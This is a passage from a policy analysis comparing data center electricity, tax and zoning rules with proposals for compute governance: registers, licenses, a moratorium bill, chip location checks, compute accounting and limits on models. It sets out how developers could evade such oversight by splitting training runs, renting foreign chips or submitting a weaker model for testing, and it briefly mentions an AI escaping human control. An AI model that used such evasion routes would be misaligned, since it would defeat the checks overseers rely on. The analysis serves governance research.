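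JLARC's figures give a rough cost for the site. Virginia's data centers occupy 63 million square feet and draw about 5,050 megawatts, or about 20 megawatts for a typical 250,000-square-foot building. Such a building costs $250 million to $325 million to build and equip, so a 100-megawatt site would cost $1.25 billion to $1.63 billion. Equipment accounts for about 68 percent of that, or $170 million to $221 million a year if it lasts five years.

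Next, suppose the site earns the same operating margin as Amazon's cloud business, which was 39.5 percent in early 2025 (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, *From Barrier to Bridge*, 2026). If equipment were its only cost, the site would need revenue of $281 million to $365 million a year. Its profit would be $111 million to $144 million a year, or about $56 million to $72 million over six months.

This estimate could be wrong in either direction. It leaves out electricity, staff and the building, which a site's revenue must also cover, and it doesn't account for AI chips being more expensive than the servers in an average Virginia data center. Both omissions make the estimate too low. But Amazon's margin includes profits from software, and a company that only rents out computing power may earn much less. At half Amazon's margin, six months would be worth about $21 million to $27 million. The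 BloombergNEF estimate for the Texas audit implies a cost of up to $30 million for a delayed site of this size, which lies between the two results.

The strict tariff here is AEP Ohio's. After the ramp-up, a customer that reserves 100 megawatts must pay for at least 82.5 of them. Exelon and AEP's higher estimate at Susquehanna, $292,000 per megawatt per year, can serve as the price, though it is probably too high because it includes surcharges and taxes.

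| The site's highest demand | Megawatts it pays for but does not use | Yearly cost of the minimum bill |
|---|---|---|
| 82.5 MW or more | 0 | Nothing |
| 70 MW | 12.5 | $3.7 million |
| 50 MW | 32.5 | $9.5 million |
| None, because the site never opens | 82.5 | $24 million |

A developer that expects to fill its site can almost ignore the tariff, since the minimum bill costs it nothing and opening six months earlier is worth tens of millions of dollars in profit. If the site ran at half its capacity, it would earn about half as much, and opening six months earlier would be worth only $28 million to $36 million. The minimum bill would then cost the developer $76 million over the eight years after the ramp-up. The tariff therefore deters developers that doubt they will find enough customers much more than those that expect to, which fits the way requests disappeared in Ohio.

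By the same calculation, taxes matter more than tariffs. JLARC estimates that Virginia's exemption saves $9 million to $15.5 million on a typical new building, or $45 million to $78 million for our 100-megawatt site. That is about what the site would gain by opening six months earlier. The owner saves again each time it replaces its servers, so over 15 to 20 years the exemption could be worth about as much as the profit from opening a year or two earlier.

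Differences in waiting times can be larger still. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi et al., 2026) cites current waits of five to seven years in Northern Virginia. If a developer can get power three years sooner in another state, the time saved is likely to outweigh a strict tariff or the loss of a tax exemption there. A rule that slows connections can therefore drive away more construction than one that raises the price of connecting.

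### When a rule can move a project

Rules have the most influence before a company commits to a site, when it may have several similar sites to choose from and a tax exemption or a faster grid study can settle the choice. Once it has bought land, secured zoning and signed a power contract, moving means starting most of that work again. Beale redesigned its cooling after Tucson refused to annex the site, and Amazon accepted the grid charges at Susquehanna. No developer in the American cases is known to have abandoned a site after a refusal and reopened the project elsewhere. La Osa's developer may still do so, since Pinal County refused its project only in August 2026.

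Developers' early choices are also the hardest to observe. If a company looked only at Indiana because of Ohio's tariff, AEP Ohio would never have received a request from it. The lack of known moves is therefore good evidence about projects that authorities have already refused, but weak evidence about how companies first choose among states.

How much rules affect location also depends on the kind of computing. AI training, unlike most cloud services, does not have to be near users. JLARC found that Virginia's remote counties cannot compete for cloud data centers but may be able to attract AI training. Training also takes place at far fewer sites, which Bashir and colleagues put at a few dozen, compared with hundreds for running finished models. One company's decision about a training campus can therefore move hundreds of megawatts or more at once, and the company can choose from a wider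 area. The Chinese engineers who flew hard drives to Malaysia show that training can move to another country when a rule makes it worthwhile.

Qu and colleagues modeled what would happen if computing could move wherever power was available. They divided the world into more than 4,000 regions and placed only some of the work without regard to network delay. In their results, building in better-supplied regions could bring more than 95 percent of delayed capacity online in 2030 and cut construction costs by 44 to 47 percent. Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula came out best.

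Companies have not already moved, despite savings that large. The model accounts for energy, water, fiber, land and financing, but a company also needs permission to use the chips. In the Arabian Peninsula, that permission comes from the US government, which negotiated limits with G42 and Humain one license at a time. Companies may also hesitate to put their most valuable models under a foreign government's jurisdiction. Electricity rules may therefore have less influence than export controls on which country companies choose for training.

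A rule that sets a high price mostly affects developers that are unsure of their customers, and it affects all developers equally only if neighboring authorities charge something similar. A rule that refuses a project can stop even the most profitable one, but only at sites the authority controls and only if the developer cannot get what the authority withholds from another source. Developers could replace what Tucson withheld much more easily than what Singapore's pause or the American chip controls withheld.

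Delays fall between the two, because a long enough wait can cost a developer as much as a tax. According to JLARC, Virginia's utilities appear able to delay service to a data center when the transmission system cannot support it, but it is less clear whether they may do so when the region has too few power plants. JLARC recommended giving them explicit authority to delay such customers, though not to deny them service. A one-year delay that left half of our 100-megawatt site empty would cost $56 million to $72 million in profit, about as much as six to eight years of AEP Ohio's minimum bill.

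### Building stays in crowded places

Developers are mostly staying in places where rules and costs are getting worse, which suggests that they don't move easily in response to either. Northern Virginia has 13 percent of the world's reported data center capacity, according to JLARC, and in 2024 developers had another 1,500 megawatts under construction in the state and 2,900 in earlier stages, despite long waits for power and growing objections from residents. JLARC estimates that by 2040 a typical household served by Dominion could pay $14 to $37 a month more for generation and transmission, before inflation.

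Ma finds that data centers have remained clustered around Northern Virginia, Dallas-Fort Worth and Phoenix, and have spread only gradually toward the edges of smaller cities. Georgia had 63 active data centers and another 249 announced at the end of 2025, most of them in metropolitan Atlanta, according to WABE's *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*. Chen and colleagues project that fewer than ten regions will account for nearly two-thirds of the six companies' data center electricity demand in 2030. Ireland is among the largest of these regions, despite its restrictions on grid connections around Dublin.

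Opposition has grown in the meantime. Opponents blocked or delayed an estimated $98 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2025, more than in all previous quarters since 2023 combined, according to figures from the research group Data Center Watch cited in *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026). That total combines canceled and delayed projects, so it is a poor measure of how many had to find another site.

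Data center clusters have advantages that a new location takes years to match. In Northern Virginia, companies can exchange data quickly with neighboring data centers, hire from a large pool of experienced electricians and technicians, and expand campuses they already own. These benefits may outweigh higher costs and longer waits for power, especially for cloud services that cannot move far. A company with an early place in the queue has another reason to stay, since it would have to start again somewhere else.

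Companies that build outside an established data center area often stay nearby. In 2024, seven Virginia localities that had no data centers had recently approved campuses or were reviewing applications. Stakeholders told JLARC that developers were moving there because finding land and dealing with local regulation had become harder in Northern Virginia. This is some of the best evidence that local rules affect where companies build, but the projects would still be subject to Virginia's tax law and, in most cases, draw on the same regional grid.

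Most of the evidence on clustering predates the rules in the eight cases. Ma's data and JLARC's interviews end in 2024, before AEP Ohio's tariff, FERC's orders on large loads and the 2026 retreat from tax exemptions. Buildings that opened in the years they cover also reflect decisions companies made several years earlier. Ohio, Illinois and Arizona will be a better test over the next two or three years, because they suspended or ended their exemptions within a few months of each other while most of their neighbors kept theirs. If new projects in those three states fall behind those in neighboring states with similar waits for power, taxes will have moved investment.

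## What the cases imply for overseeing compute

Proposals for compute oversight are meant to directly control what data centers compute, which the rules on power were not written to do. Some proposals apply to a site or a chip, others to the company that runs the data center, the company that develops the AI model, or a single training run, the long computation that produces a model. In the eight cases, companies changed whatever a rule applied to when that was cheap. For example, Beale replaced its water supply, and Chinese firms rented chips they could not buy.

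The table applies the same test to the main proposals.

| Proposal | What the rule attaches to | Who may refuse | What a company could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| National register | Large data centers, sometimes training runs | Nobody | Stay below the threshold or build abroad |
| National licenses | Data centers, developers and training runs | A national regulator | Train abroad or split a run among providers |
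| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | Sites, and chips for export | Congress, by leaving the halt in place | Rent space in data centers that already exist |
| Treaty with inspections and chip checks | Chips, and training runs above a cap | Member governments | Use chips that the treaty does not cover |
| Certification of countries | Countries | An international body, backed by members' trade rules | Work in a country with its own chips and customers |
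| British call for an agreement | Developers | Nobody so far | Stay outside the agreement |
| Limits proposed by OpenAI's leaders | Models | The AI companies themselves | Decline to join |

### Definitions that survive restructuring

A register only requires companies to report, while a license requires permission first. The United States briefly had a federal reporting rule, under an executive order of October 2023. It covered computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second with fast internal connections, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). At the 16-bit precision common in AI, that threshold equals about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would draw roughly 140 megawatts. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari considers the order proof that such reporting is workable, although nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if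 companies tried to cheat.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggested licenses for much smaller projects, such as training runs above 10²⁴ operations and data centers with more than 1,000 advanced chips. A data center with 1,000 H100s would draw about 1.4 megawatts and, at full speed, could finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. Licensed operators would have to account for every chip they bought and report customers that train the most advanced models. They could not sell computing to unlicensed developers.

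The duty on operators closes the gap that let INF Tech, a Chinese company, use chips in Jakarta that an Indonesian company owned. Indonesia's government would not have learned anything about the customer from a building permit.

Splitting a project is harder to prevent in computing than in electricity. AEP Ohio adds up all the buildings on one site, and PJM wanted to count some affiliated facilities within a mile. Those definitions work fairly well because the parts of a campus share land and power lines, whereas the parts of a training run need only a network connection. Ansari cites a calculation by the research organization RAND that a developer could have disguised the training of BLOOM, a 2022 language model, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. If the developer bought the jobs from different cloud companies, each company would see only a small customer.

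Training is harder when the chips are far apart, because they have to exchange data. But startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) across continents, over ordinary internet connections. The largest models have far more parameters, and it is unclear whether the method would work for them. A developer in a hurry would probably still prefer one large cluster, unless a rule made it illegal.

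A threshold therefore has to count everything one customer and its affiliates use, at every provider. No cloud company can see its rivals' records, so someone else has to add up the total. Duplicate requests lead electricity planners to overestimate demand, whereas a regulator would underestimate a training run hidden among many small jobs.

### What power regulators already know

A register of compute could build on information that utilities already collect. A utility learns where a campus will be, how much power it will need and when, often years before any chips arrive. After the campus opens, the utility meters its use. Texas is surveying more than 400 data centers, PJM proposed a registry of large loads, and FERC has suggested that applicants disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere.

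The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) has the widest reach of these bodies. It keeps a register of companies that must follow its reliability standards and has been working on how to add large loads to it. Congress gave NERC authority over users of the high-voltage grid as well as owners and operators, including in Texas and in the territories of public power agencies that FERC mostly cannot regulate. The register could therefore cover a data center in Dallas and one served by the Tennessee Valley Authority under the same definition, but not a campus with no grid connection.

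Federal energy surveys provide less information. Utilities report sales to the Energy Information Administration by broad customer class, which groups most data centers with shops and offices. The agency's survey of power plants misses off-grid generators. In Southaven, the best public count of xAI's turbines came from a lawsuit.

None of these bodies needs to know which company will use the chips, how many there are or what they are computing. Electricity use gives only a rough indication. Training BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari. That averages 150 kilowatts, which would be 0.03 percent of the full load of a 500-megawatt campus. A much larger training run would show up in power data, but it could look like a climate simulation or other heavy computing. Ansari found no published study of how often someone using power data would mistake one for the other.

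Cloud companies have better information. Software that examines chip activity, network traffic and power use inside a data center has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. The researchers tested it on cooperative users, and a customer who tried to deceive it might succeed.

A regulator could learn more from electricity records and chip sales together than from either alone. Suppose a company has bought 10,000 H100s but its registered sites draw only 5 megawatts. That is enough power for about 3,600 chips, so the regulator can ask where the other 6,400 are. This check doesn't require access to the company's code, but it does require a law that lets a chip seller, a utility and a federal agency compare confidential records, which they now have no common reason to share.

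### A halt that only Congress can end

PJM's shortage showed that nobody could refuse a data center on behalf of the whole region. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data center until Congress passes laws on AI.

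Those laws would have to require the federal government to approve AI products before release, share the industry's wealth with the public and prevent AI from displacing workers. They would also have to ensure that new data centers do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, and let affected communities reject the projects. Even then, the halt would continue until a law expressly ended it. A deadlocked Congress would therefore leave the halt in place, whereas a deadlock at FERC lets a section 205 proposal take effect.

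Companies would find it hard to avoid the bill's definition of a data center by restructuring. The bill treats connected sites under common control as one, so xAI's turbines in Southaven would probably count as part of Colossus 2 despite the state line. It covers any site that develops or operates AI models "at scale", with no minimum size. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that has very dense server racks or liquid cooling, regardless of its stated purpose. The bill does not define "at scale", so small operators could not be sure whether the law applied to them.

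The halt would also apply to projects already under construction, so developers could not protect themselves by securing approvals early, as Beale did. The ban on upgrades might stop owners from replacing old servers.

When Singapore paused, Johor could take the projects that Singapore turned away because Johor could still get American chips. The bill's export clause would address this problem by barring exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers in any country without laws "comparable" to the ones the bill demands of Congress. Hardly any country could meet that test at first, because the bill's demands include union jobs and a ban on subsidies as well as safety reviews. In practice, the bill would stop construction in the United States and keep most American chips from reaching new AI data centers abroad.

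However, the bill does not mention renting computing power. American developers could still rent it in foreign data centers that already have chips, and foreign developers could rent it in Virginia. Existing capacity would become more valuable, and other countries would have a strong reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers.

Divided authority would also complicate enforcement. The energy secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but counties and states issue most of the permits a data center needs. The secretary would publish quarterly reports on each data center's energy use, finances and land agreements. Thompson and Richesin (2026), analysts at S&P Global, conclude that this would nearly end non-disclosure agreements. The reports would be less useful for finding duplicate requests, because the bill defines a data center by its buildings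 and equipment, which a pending project does not yet have.

In March, the Associated Press thought the moratorium bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS, 2026). By July, the House energy committee was preparing to vote on data center legislation that did not include a moratorium, according to Siegel and Portuondo's *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (2026). Thompson and Richesin wrote that the plan's breadth and vagueness suggested "theatrics".

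The national moratorium bill's prospects have improved since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Two weeks later, a group of current and newly elected House Democrats called for its passage, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Frank Pallone, the energy committee's senior Democrat, also supports a moratorium, according to Food & Water Watch's campaign page *Congress*. Sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in January, and President Trump, whose administration wants more data centers, could veto it.

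### Certifying countries instead of companies

A national halt cannot bind other governments, so Trager and colleagues propose pressuring them through trade. An International AI Organization would certify countries whose laws and regulators meet minimum standards for civilian AI. Members would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The proposal is partly modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

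A country might have to adopt these trade restrictions itself to be certified. Punishing a country that breaks an international agreement normally takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to others. If every member's law already includes the restrictions, governments have to make an effort to avoid applying them.

The proposal also borrows the "no undercut" rule from existing export control groups. Members tell each other which sales they refuse, so that a buyer turned down by one cannot buy from another. FERC's suggested disclosure duty covers only pending requests. A record of refusals would be more useful against a company that applies in one country after another.

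The Clean Air Act works in a similar way, and the dispute in Southaven shows where certification can fail. The EPA approves each state's plan, much as the proposed organization would certify a country, but Mississippi still exempted xAI's turbines. Trager and colleagues anticipate part of this problem, since their organization would assess whether a country can enforce its rules as well as whether it has them. But its main sanction would be to decertify the whole country, a drastic response to one lenient decision. The ruling against Mississippi's reading of the rules came from a suit by the NAACP, and an international scheme would need some equivalent, such as a complaints procedure open to people in neighboring countries.

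Import restrictions would be much harder to apply than chip controls. A customs officer can identify a server but cannot tell whether an uncertified model helped design a car part or write a program. Trager and colleagues concede that software is hard to control. Even the chip controls depend on the few countries that dominate the supply chain. The United States has more than half of the world's data center capacity, and it is hard to imagine other members cutting it off. Trager and colleagues warn that if a market that size left, other countries might leave too.

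Certification sets a common minimum and leaves each country free to be stricter, so developers could shop for looser rules. If the shared minimum were 30 percent green power, Malaysia's current level, a developer could still choose Malaysia over Singapore, which demands more, but neither country could go below 30 percent. For AI safety, a minimum is probably better than a uniform rule, because the greatest danger comes from the least careful country. A uniform rule makes more sense for dividing the costs of a shared grid, where any difference between neighbors lets someone avoid paying.

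On November 30, 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that could become a first attempt at such a minimum. He wants the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will lead in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, developers should report incidents quickly, and independent experts should check their work. The government also wants to keep AI away from people who would misuse it. It has not proposed a limit on compute, a license or a body with the power to refuse anything. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish more detailed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

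A vaguer agreement may attract more members. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a vote in the Senate. The United States joined and later left. Britain could also have to choose between strict rules and more members, because the governments with the most compute have the most to lose from strict rules.

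### Checking chips under a treaty

A treaty could cap the size of training runs directly. Its members would then have to know where the chips are and how they are being used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips over searching for hidden data centers. Few factories make advanced chips, whereas a government could hide a data center or spread a training run among several.

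The simplest check would be for inspectors to visit each declared data center, count its chips, and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin immediately if they were willing to let foreign inspectors in.

The chips could also report their own locations. A trusted server would send a chip a coded question and time the reply, which cannot travel faster than light. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so the round trip over fiber would take at least 25 milliseconds. If a server in Kuala Lumpur got a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip could not be in Shenzhen. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method is too coarse to separate places as close as Singapore and the data center parks in Johor, which are about a millisecond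 apart. Ordinary network delays could hide which side of the strait a chip was on.

Location checks would not detect companies renting chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest verifying how companies use chips through "compute accounting". A data center would log its work, inspectors would confirm the log by re-running samples of that work, and the operator would show that too little computing time remained for a forbidden training run.

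Inspectors would have to check a much larger share of the work at the biggest data centers, where companies have the most secrets to protect. Suppose inspectors can account for 95 percent of the work that H100s do in 30 days. At a data center with 1,000 chips, the remaining 5 percent is about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, well below the 10²⁴ that Trager and colleagues would license. With 100,000 chips, it is about 1.3 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the 10²⁵ operations above which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

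*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes inspecting each AI chip with a second processor sealed in the same case. This processor would record what the chip did and confirm particular facts without revealing the rest. It could also enforce rules, for example by requiring several governments to approve a large training run. The chip would stop working if its owner failed to install regular updates, perhaps every three months. The seal would have to withstand attacks by governments.

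Ansari assessed 20 such mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the furthest from ready. Inspections and export controls exist, but counting operations on the chip itself still needs research. He cites estimates that this work will take 18 months to 4 years, and that it will take another 4 years before enough of the world's chips have the feature. Until then, a company could avoid the checks by using older chips. Ansari also warns that the plan relies on a handful of companies making all the advanced chips, which may no longer be true by the time the technology is ready.

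### Limits on the model itself

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a rule that would not depend on where a model is trained. In November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people and requiring proof of adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

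Pachocki suggested measuring models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p* to each word that actually comes next, its perplexity is the geometric mean of 1/*p*. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on models would set a minimum perplexity.

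A company could not escape such a limit by moving a data center, renting chips or splitting a training run, because the measurement applies to the finished model. But it could build a very capable product from a model above the floor by training it further on particular tasks or combining several models. It could also submit a weaker model for testing. Scher and Thiergart treat this substitution as a separate problem, because a verifier has to confirm that the model it tests is the one in use.

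The proposal also leaves the decision with the companies that want to build the models. A developer that refused to join would face no penalty unless governments added one. They could do so through the compute rules, for instance by barring licensed data centers from selling computing to a developer that exceeded the limit.

### The case against a central authority

Local control has advantages that a national or international compute regulator could weaken. Local officials pay attention to harms that a regulator concerned with AI safety might ignore. Tucson's refusal greatly reduced Project Blue's expected water use, and La Osa's developer shrank its plan before the county voted. Thompson and Richesin report that in 2026 the Seminole Nation of Oklahoma banned data centers on its land after a company asked its council to sign a non-disclosure agreement. South Dakota now forbids the state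 government to override local limits, the opposite of West Virginia's approach.

When states set different rules, regulators can also compare the results to see what works, which they could not do under a single national tariff. AEP Ohio's tariff gave the first good evidence of how much of the local demand was speculative, and other states can copy the tariff or avoid its mistakes.

A central body can also loosen the rules for everyone at once. One order in January 2025 ended federal reporting on large computing clusters. Four months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security abandoned its limits on chip exports to most of the world before they took effect. No single decision could have removed the large-load tariffs in 36 states.

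A regulator with the power to refuse might use it to help allies or punish critics. The Justice Department's attempt to end the NAACP's suit shows how far a government may go to protect an AI project it considers important. Ansari warns that large AI companies could use licensing to keep out smaller rivals. Chips that governments can switch off remotely would make abuse by governments more dangerous, because the countries that control the chips would have power over every country that imports them.

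International bodies are often slow as well. Cihon and colleagues note that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. They argue that a badly designed central institution could be worse than none, since it might block better efforts. Moving to another forum can help, as it did when talks on landmines stalled and governments that wanted a ban negotiated one elsewhere.

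These arguments are strongest where mistakes are local and governments can correct them. If Ohio sets its minimum bill too high, it loses some investment but can change the tariff. An AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon, or that escaped human control, would harm people far from the place that permitted it, and governments could not compare the results of different policies in time to prevent the harm. Divided authority also favors powerful countries. Cihon and colleagues found that the United States led most successful attempts to move negotiations from one forum to another, while poorer countries struggle to attend every meeting.

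The most defensible central authority would therefore be narrow. It could refuse the largest training runs and collect reports from the operators able to host them. The governments that now handle land, water and electricity rates could keep doing so, and any of them could set stricter rules. The central authority's legal limits should be hard to loosen, which is a reason to put them in a statute instead of an executive order.

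### Where the comparison with electricity breaks down

The cases are a useful guide to how companies respond to divided authority, but computing is easier to move than power. A substation stays where it is for decades. The American rule on rented computing begins at 760 H100s, which would fit in about 95 servers weighing roughly 12 tonnes, a load for one large truck. A customer who rents computing can move to a data center in another country without shipping anything. The cases therefore probably understate how quickly developers would respond to a strict compute rule, at least for training.

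Unlike most utilities, cloud companies can refuse customers, and Ansari notes that they already suspend accounts routinely. A compute regulator could therefore work through operators without first removing a duty to serve.

Compute thresholds also go out of date faster than power thresholds. A megawatt will mean the same thing in ten years, so FERC can define a large load once and rarely revisit the definition. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a limit of 10²⁵ operations will cover fewer dangerous models each year unless someone lowers it. A utility studies a campus once, before connecting it, but a compute regulator's work continues after the data center opens, because the same chips could run a shopping site's recommendations in March and train a dangerous model in June.

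Electricity regulators weigh cost and reliability, and have no mandate to judge the AI that a data center runs. A commission that refused power to a campus because it distrusted the tenant's AI would probably lose in court, even if its worries were justified, and its staff would have no way to assess those worries. Legislators could make a power connection depend on a compute license from another agency, much as a developer now needs zoning approval before it can build. The utility would only have to check that the license existed.
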